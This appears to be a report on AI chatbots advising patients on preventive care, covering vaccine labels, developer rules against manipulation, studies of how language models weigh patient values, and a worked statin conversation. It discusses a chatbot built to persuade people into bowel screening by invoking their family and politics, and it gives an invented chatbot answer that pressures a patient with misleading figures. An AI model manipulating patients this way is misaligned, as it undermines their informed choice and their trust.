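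The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued the government. Techdirt, a technology and policy site that is strongly critical of Kennedy, cites a Danish official's objection that Denmark has free healthcare for everyone, fewer serious outcomes from the diseases it doesn't vaccinate against, and a population that trusts its institutions. CIDRAP's *‘Chaos in communication’*, from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, argues that the label adds confusion. A parent may take it to mean that experts now doubt the vaccine. A decision based only on one family's values can also overlook the protection that vaccination gives other people's children.

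In March 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked the changes (Techdirt, *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS*, 2026). The case was about whether the government had followed the legal procedure for changing the schedule and its advisory committee, so the order didn't settle whether these vaccines are a matter of personal values. The government appealed. President Trump also signed an executive order recommending fewer vaccines for most children, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*. By late September, the CDC's work on new vaccine recommendations had stopped (Stobbe, *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy*, 2026).

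Calling a choice values-dependent implies a factual claim that the benefits and harms are close enough for informed people to disagree. Officials can get this wrong by calling a clear choice a matter of taste or by presenting a close one as settled. A chatbot that copied whichever label was in force would have changed its advice on rotavirus vaccination in January and perhaps again in March, though the vaccine was the same. It would do better to tell parents that the CDC and the paediatricians disagree, and to give the numbers for a child of that age with and without the vaccine. If those numbers strongly favour vaccination, the chatbot should say so, whatever the label.

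### The developers' own rules

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec prohibit models from steering users towards the models' own agenda, whether by manipulating them psychologically, hiding relevant facts, or emphasising some facts and omitting others. They also rule out using the models to manipulate people on a large scale or to undermine human autonomy. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows them to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument. Emotional appeals must be accurate and relevant. Under the constitution, a model that would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them should suspect that it is being manipulative.

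The bowel screening chatbot ran on an OpenAI model, but it is a useful case for both sets of rules. Its agenda came from the researchers, so a ban on the model's own agenda doesn't clearly cover it. Under Anthropic's stricter test, mentioning a man's family is at least relevant, because his death from bowel cancer would hurt them, but his politics have no bearing on whether he should have a stool test. A chatbot instructed to persuade would also have to be willing to admit it. It could open with "I'm here to encourage you to get screened, and I'll tell you about the risks too." That might persuade fewer people, but users would know the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

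## Building a patient's values into an AI's answer

A chatbot can be honest about its aims and still give everyone the same advice. Two people with the same risk of a heart attack may feel very differently about taking a daily pill, and a good adviser might tell them different things. To do the same, a chatbot has to find out what each person cares about, then adjust its advice to fit. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested the second step by telling four language models what a patient wanted and measuring how much their recommendations changed.

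### Thirteen versions of the same patient

Basu took two short cases from the notes of care workers who serve people on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Basu made 13 versions of each case by adding either one of 12 statements in the patient's voice or a note that the patient had stated no preference. The statements formed six opposing pairs, on risk, cost, quality versus length of life, natural versus conventional treatment, how demanding a treatment the patient could manage, and how much say they wanted. Four models answered every version of both cases, giving 104 answers.

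The models rated how aggressive each of their own recommendations was, from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). Basu used these ratings for three measures:

- Default orientation = the average rating when the patient has stated no preference
- Value sensitivity = the change in the rating after a statement, up or down, ÷ 4, the largest change the scale allows
- Directional concordance = the share of statements for which the rating moved the expected way

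If a model rates its advice 4 by default and 3 for a patient who wants fewer side effects, its sensitivity to that statement is 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25, and the rating moves in the right direction. Basu checked the direction for only eight of the statements because others don't imply a clear one. A patient who asks for a simple plan, for example, might want more or less aggressive treatment.

| Model | Default rating | Average change, in points | Share of the possible change | Moved the expected way |
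|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 16% | 6 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 27% | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 18% | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 13% | 5 of 8 |

The models reported acknowledging the patient's preference whenever one was stated, but their ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. Basu also describes this as 3% to 7% of the possible shift, but that figure seems to come from dividing by four twice. The paper's own sensitivity index gives 13% to 27%.

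The models' statements that they had considered a patient's values are weak evidence that they used them, because Basu instructed them to integrate any stated preferences and the answer form included a true-or-false box for having done so. A patient who reads "I've taken your wish for fewer side effects into account" should also be cautious, and ask what the advice would have been without that preference.

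A small change isn't always a fault. A model whose rating starts at 2 can lower it by only one point, so it can't score above 0.25 when a patient asks for gentler care. This helps explain why Claude and Gemini moved by two points for patients who wanted to live as long as possible, but by half a point or nothing for those who put quality of life first. When these two models missed the expected direction, their ratings had stayed the same. Keeping the same rating may sometimes have been right, since a person with chest discomfort may need the same tests however they feel about side effects.

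The defaults matter most for people who don't mention their values, and few people will mention them in a seven-word question. GPT-5.2 rated its advice 4 in the heart case and 3 in the cancer case, while Claude rated its own 2 in both. But Basu ran every version only once, so each model's default comes from two answers, one per case. The models also rated their own advice, and no clinician checked the scores, so one model's 4 might describe the same treatment as another model's 2.

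*Measuring risk preferences in large language models using adaptive binary search* (Cohen, Littor and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid self-grading. The method looks for the point where a model switches between preferring lower-risk and higher-risk options, adjusting each question based on the model's earlier answers. Cohen, Littor and colleagues note that previous attempts to measure models' risk preferences gave mixed results.

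Neither of Basu's cases involved prevention, where it can be harder to tell which choice a preference supports. One of the statements was "I prefer the safest option even if potential benefit is smaller." For a patient on chemotherapy, that suggests milder treatment. Someone considering a statin could mean that they want to avoid the pill's side effects, or that they want to do everything possible to avoid a heart attack. A chatbot couldn't tell which from the statement alone, so it would need to ask what the person wants to be safe from.

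### Prompts meant to make values count

Basu then tried six changes to the instructions, using only GPT-5.2 and the heart case. With the original instructions, the rating moved in the expected direction for four of the eight statements.

| Extra instruction | Value sensitivity (0.167 without it) | Moved the expected way |
|---|---|---|
| Score each treatment on several criteria | 0.229 | 5 of 8 |
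| Report your own default orientation first | 0.229 | 5 of 8 |
| Explain what you would advise a patient with the opposite values | 0.229 | 4 of 8 |
| Follow examples of how values should shift advice | 0.229 | 4 of 8 |
| List the patient's values before recommending | 0.146 | 4 of 8 |
| Have a second prompt audit the advice | 0.167 | 4 of 8 |

None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the ratings. The audit couldn't have had any effect, because Basu recorded the auditor's comments but didn't use them to revise the advice, so it happens to show how much the ratings vary by chance. Its first step repeated the original instructions exactly, and 2 of the 13 ratings still changed. Asking for the opposite advice and listing the values also changed only two ratings each, and the other three instructions changed five. An improvement from four statements to five could easily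 be due to chance.

A developer can't assume that telling an AI to "consider the patient's values" will change its advice much. They could test the instruction by running the same preventive case several times with each of two opposite patient preferences, then having clinicians judge whether the advice changes when it should.

### A label for the adviser

People could allow for a model's default orientation if they knew what it was. The Responsible AI for Social and Ethical Healthcare project has proposed that medical AI tools carry a "Values In the Model" label. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School led the paper that sets out the idea, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*

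*Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* illustrates its proposal with an invented 60-year-old man with back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that earns a fee for each service recommends a scan, while one tuned by an insurer recommends waiting and perhaps physiotherapy. A doctor could defend either, but the patient can't see that money may have influenced the advice. In a second case, a young woman in hospital with anorexia refuses to eat enough, and her doctors must decide whether to feed her by tube against her will. Of the clinicians asked, 47% put her autonomy first and 53% put preventing harm first. Fourteen language models were also split.

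Developers would supply part of the label by disclosing whether they had built the system to favour a particular side, for example by maximising a hospital's income. The rest would come from testing the system on a library of cases in which values conflict. Patients, doctors, insurers and others would answer the same cases, so a label could show that a system agrees with most insurers but disagrees with most patients. The proposers expect to replace the cases regularly, because the cases will probably end up in developers' training data.

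One label per model would not be enough, since Basu found that GPT-5.2's default differed between heart disease and cancer. Words such as "conservative" would also be unclear for prevention, for the same reason as "safest". A statin label would be more informative if it gave the ten-year risk at which the system starts recommending statins to people who state no preference. A patient with a 4% risk could then see, for example, that one chatbot recommends statins from 3% and another from 7%.

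Patients may still struggle to use such a label. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 people to see either a standard disclaimer or a fuller set of cards about the risks of language models. The cards lowered trust in AI for health information by about 0.45 standard deviations, and cards about health lowered it further. But overall they didn't make people more confident about when to rely on AI. They raised confidence among people who knew more about AI and lowered it among those who enjoyed analytical thinking less. Because the cards described errors rather than priorities, the result may not fully apply to value labels. Still, labels may be more useful to a clinic choosing software than to a patient who has three minutes.

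### Whose values rank the options?

A different approach is to build AI that works from the patient's values instead of its own. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, argued for this using the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. According to *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, the system ranked treatments by how much they lengthened life and ignored quality of life. A patient who would give up a few months of life to avoid severe side effects would see a list based on someone else's priorities. The article calls this machine paternalism, because the values come from the system's programmers. McDougall proposes "value-flexible" AI, which responds to each patient's values and goals and helps doctors discuss them.

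Patients are free to pick the third treatment on an AI's list, but they often give recommendations a lot of weight, as half of those interviewed about lung screening did. A list with the longest survival at the top also looks like a plain medical finding, so a patient may not realise there is anything to disagree with. Patients' freedom to choose differently means more when the system states what it ranked the treatments by.

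Even advice that matches a patient's values needs an explanation. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* describes a hypothetical patient, Alice, who prefers a longer life to a comfortable one because she hopes to see her granddaughter born. She wants chemotherapy only if it is likely to keep her alive until the birth, but software that maximises length of life might recommend it for a few extra weeks, which might not be enough. If the software gives no reasons, she can't tell whether its advice fits what she wants, even when it does. A chatbot that tells a man to take a statin "because you said a daily pill wouldn't bother you" lets him correct it if it has misunderstood him.

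In *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025) point out that people rarely make big decisions alone. Someone buying a house asks relatives, reads websites and pays a lawyer, yet consent to medical treatment often rests on one conversation with a doctor. They think AI could be "scaffolding" that helps people work out what vague values mean for a particular choice. In their plan, the patient first talks to a doctor, then questions the AI at home for as long as they like. The AI writes a report on what the patient asked and what they still don't seem to understand, which the doctor uses in a final conversation.

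Allen and colleagues also see risks in this approach. The order and wording of an AI's questions could suggest how much length of life is worth giving up for comfort. An AI could also settle someone's doubts while they are still forming a preference. And patients may defer to a computer because it seems objective. Allen and colleagues suggest showing people several ways to weigh the outcomes and asking them to explain their reasoning. A short exchange leaves little time for that, but the AI can at least avoid treating a patient's first answer as final.

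### Guessing instead of asking

An AI could save time by inferring a person's values from what it already knows about them. The debate over this idea mostly concerns patients who can no longer decide for themselves. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes a 2014 proposal to survey many people and predict an unconscious patient's wishes from characteristics such as age, education and religion. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* sets out the common objection that such decisions should reflect the patient's own values, not those of people who resemble them.

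Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a newer version, a language model trained further on the patient's own data. They cite a similar early prototype that predicted preferences with up to 70.6% accuracy, which equals or exceeds the accuracy relatives typically achieve. Critics worry about privacy, about whether social media posts reflect what someone values, and about harm to family relationships. Earp and colleagues accept some of these concerns but think careful design and regulation can address them. They argue that doctors should use the best approximation available when nobody can ask the patient.

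That justification doesn't apply to a man choosing whether to take a statin, because he can answer for himself. A prediction that is 70% accurate would be wrong for three people in ten. He may also never have thought about statins, in which case his old messages contain no preference about them.

An AI could still use personal data to decide what to ask. Earp and colleagues mention a proposal in which the software drafts a person's instructions for future care and the person corrects them. Similarly, a chatbot with permission to use past conversations could write, "You've mentioned that you often forget tablets. Does that matter here?"

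### Trials with patients

According to *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, published in October 2026, the evidence so far supports "cautious interest" in AI for these decisions. The paper cites a review of 39 publications that were too varied to combine into one estimate.

Letting patients ask a chatbot whatever they liked made no clear difference in a trial at a US hospital. *Chatbot Use by Patients Seeking Urogynecologic Consultation* (Wood, O'Sullivan and Tunitsky-Bitton, 2026) randomly assigned 125 patients with prolapse, incontinence or other urinary symptoms to use ChatGPT-4o before their visit, after it or not at all. Decisional conflict was low in all three groups and didn't differ between them, either straight away or three months later. Patients' understanding of their diagnosis and satisfaction with the visit were also similar.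 The chatbot's answers were at the reading level of the last two years of US high school, which is too hard for many adults.

These patients already had symptoms and an appointment with a specialist, who may have answered most of their questions. A healthy person who asks about prevention may have no such visit, so a chatbot could help or mislead them more. But the result is no reason to expect that access to a chatbot alone will make preventive decisions easier.

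A more structured aid did better with patients considering a knee replacement for arthritis. It provided educational material, asked about patients' preferences, and predicted each person's benefits and risks from surgery. Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues (2025), in *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care*, compared 101 patients who used the full aid with 100 who received only the educational material.

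| Outcome | Full AI aid | Education only |
|---|---|---|
| Decision quality score | 84 | 71 |
| Treatment matched the patient's preference | 91% | 76% |
| Decisional conflict | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Regret after 6 to 9 months | 18 | 27 |
| Knee health after 6 to 9 months | 70 | 47 |

Appointments took about as long in both groups, and similar shares of patients had the operation, so the large difference in knee health is hard to explain. The aid may have helped the right people choose surgery, but knee health was similar at three months, and patients knew which version they had received, which could have affected how they rated their knees. An earlier trial of 129 patients by the same group, *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material* (Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues, 2021), also found improvements in shared decision-making and satisfaction, but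 the later trial did not.

The knee aid contains the parts a preventive aid would need, namely personal risks, expected benefits and questions about preferences, but the trial can't show which of them helped. Patients with a painful knee also know what they hope to gain, and they can tell within months whether they got it, which someone who takes a statin can't do.

Genetic testing for inherited cancer risk is closer to prevention. *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education* reports a small pilot trial in which people who used a chatbot averaged 33 out of 100 for decisional conflict, compared with 53 in the comparison group. They also had less regret, but their knowledge rose by only about half a point out of ten, hardly more than the comparison group's. The chatbot may have made people feel surer without teaching them much, but the trial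 was too small to settle the question.

*A Guideline-Concordant Chatbot Framework for Structured Colorectal Cancer Screening* (2026) is the only one of these studies that covers a preventive service, bowel screening. It describes a Chinese chatbot that asks for one missing fact at a time, such as age, smoking or family history. The chatbot collected complete information from all 50 people who tried it, and all 50 recommendations matched the guidelines. This is good evidence that a chatbot can gather medical facts in short steps. However, those facts did not include what people wanted, and the study did not measure whether they made informed choices.

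Facts gathered this way are reliable only if the chatbot understands ordinary speech, since a patient might write "my morning pill for my nerves" instead of "20 mg of fluoxetine". In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026) tested an aid for choosing antidepressants in 500 conversations with simulated patients. The aid had to match what each patient wrote to the right medical term. Its first choice was correct 81.9% of the time for patients with good health literacy but only 47.6% for those with limited literacy, and its recommendations were also less accurate for the second group.

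Simulated patients can behave differently from real ones, so the exact percentages may not hold, but the problem probably applies to prevention too. A man who mentions that his "sugar's a bit up" is reporting something that affects his risk from a statin, and a chatbot should ask him what he means before continuing.

### Three minutes on a statin

Suppose a 60-year-old man has a 10% risk of a heart attack or stroke over ten years. His doctor has offered him a moderate-dose statin, and he asks a chatbot about it while waiting for a bus. No trial has tested the exchange below as a whole. Good evidence supports some of its lines, and the rest are based on judgment.

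> You can take a statin or not, and I can go through the main numbers in about three minutes. Do you have time now?

The first half makes the decision explicit, which the Cochrane reviewers require of any decision aid. Three minutes may well be enough for the basics, since a three-minute video about lung screening led to nearly as many informed choices as a 16-page booklet. Asking how much time he has is a judgment call. If he has only one minute, the chatbot could give the numbers and save the question about values for later.

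The chatbot should also check where his 10% came from, because a figure from the old US calculator would make the benefit below look nearly twice as large as it is.

> Of 1,000 people with your risk, 100 would have a heart attack or stroke over ten years if none of them took a statin, and 75 would if they all did. The statin would prevent a heart attack or stroke for 25 people and wouldn't change that outcome for the other 975.

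These numbers are for a 25% reduction in risk. There is strong evidence for giving absolute numbers rather than relative ones, and strong support for showing a picture of the whole group, which the chatbot could add as a grid of 1,000 person icons.

> Because of the pill, about 12 of the 1,000 get a diabetes diagnosis and about 11 get muscle pain or weakness, usually mild. About 1 has serious muscle damage. All 1,000 take a pill every day.

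The harms use the same denominator as the benefit, which the research on number formats also supports. Including the last sentence is a judgment call, made because people can easily overlook having to take a pill every day when they compare medical outcomes.

The diabetes figure depends heavily on blood sugar. It is roughly 30 per 1,000 in the quarter of people who start with the highest levels and 6 per 1,000 among everyone else. If he has said his blood sugar is high, the chatbot should give the higher number. The dose also matters, because the high-intensity statin that the US guideline favours at his risk would increase both the benefit and the number of diabetes diagnoses.

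> The 25 could be closer to 35, depending on how much the pill lowers your cholesterol, and nobody can tell which of the 1,000 you would be.

This one sentence covers both kinds of uncertainty. The 35 comes from the US guideline panel's assumption for a moderate dose. In the experiment on COVID-19 statistics, a numerical range reduced trust less than a vague warning did. Limiting the doubt to one sentence is a judgment call, and it leaves out that most of the trials were much shorter than ten years.

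> How much would taking a pill every day for ten years bother you?

*Advancing Knowledge of Values-Clarification Processes During Complex Decision-Making Among Older Adults* describes a fuller values-clarification exercise for people with advanced cancer, which has seven questions and takes up to eight minutes. If there is time for only one question, the chatbot should ask about whatever is most likely to change the answer. In the earlier break-even calculations for statins, that was dislike of a daily pill, which mattered much more than the diabetes.

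No study has shown that this is the best single question. The question contains no number that might sway him, but an answer such as "a bit" doesn't settle the choice. The chatbot could then ask for the smallest benefit he would accept and compare it with the 25 people in 1,000 whom the pill helps.

Suppose he replies that he already takes a pill for his blood pressure and wouldn't notice another. He then asks what he should do.

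> I recommend taking the statin, because you said another daily pill wouldn't bother you. The latest US guideline also advises one for people at your level of risk. If you disliked pills a lot, I'd think it reasonable to say no.

The chatbot gives a recommendation only because the patient asked for one, and it labels it as one. Both choices are judgment calls, and people who think an adviser should only inform would leave the recommendation out. The stated reason lets him check that the chatbot understood him. The last sentence shows how his values affected the advice, because Basu's results suggest that a patient shouldn't assume they did. A developer would still have to confirm that the chatbot answers differently when someone hates pills.

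> You don't have to decide today. If you'd like to wait or talk it over, I can write a short note with your questions for your doctor or pharmacist.

Waiting a month adds little to his risk. Without a statin, fewer than one in 1,000 people like him has a heart attack or stroke in an average month, and the pill would prevent about a quarter of those. A month's delay therefore leads to about 2 extra heart attacks or strokes per 10,000 people. But if he had chest pain now, the chatbot should stop and tell him to get emergency help. The atrial fibrillation trials suggest that a note might help, but nobody has shown that one improves the visit.

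The chatbot's lines total just over 200 words, which take about a minute to read. That leaves him nearly two minutes to think and reply.

### A faster answer that does worse

The same man could easily get an answer like this one, invented here from faults that researchers have found in chatbots and leaflets:

> Statins are safe and taken by millions of people. They can cut your risk of a heart attack or stroke by about 25%. Muscle pain is an uncommon side effect. With your 10% risk, you should start one soon. Everyone is different, so it's a good idea to consult your doctor.

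The answer takes about 15 seconds to read, and most of it is defensible. But it gives the benefit as a relative figure with no baseline, so he might think that 250 of 1,000 people avoid a heart attack or stroke instead of 25. It describes the harm only as "uncommon", which people take to mean about 18% on average. That would be muscle pain for 180 people in 1,000 instead of 11. He could overestimate both the benefit and the harm by a factor of ten or more. The answer also doesn't mention diabetes.

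The phrase "taken by millions of people" adds pressure but no information about his own case. The AI makes its recommendation without asking what he thinks of a daily pill, so a man who hated pills would have received the same advice. It says "everyone is different", which implies that his values and circumstances might matter, but it doesn't ask about either. It then sends him to his doctor without suggesting any questions to ask.
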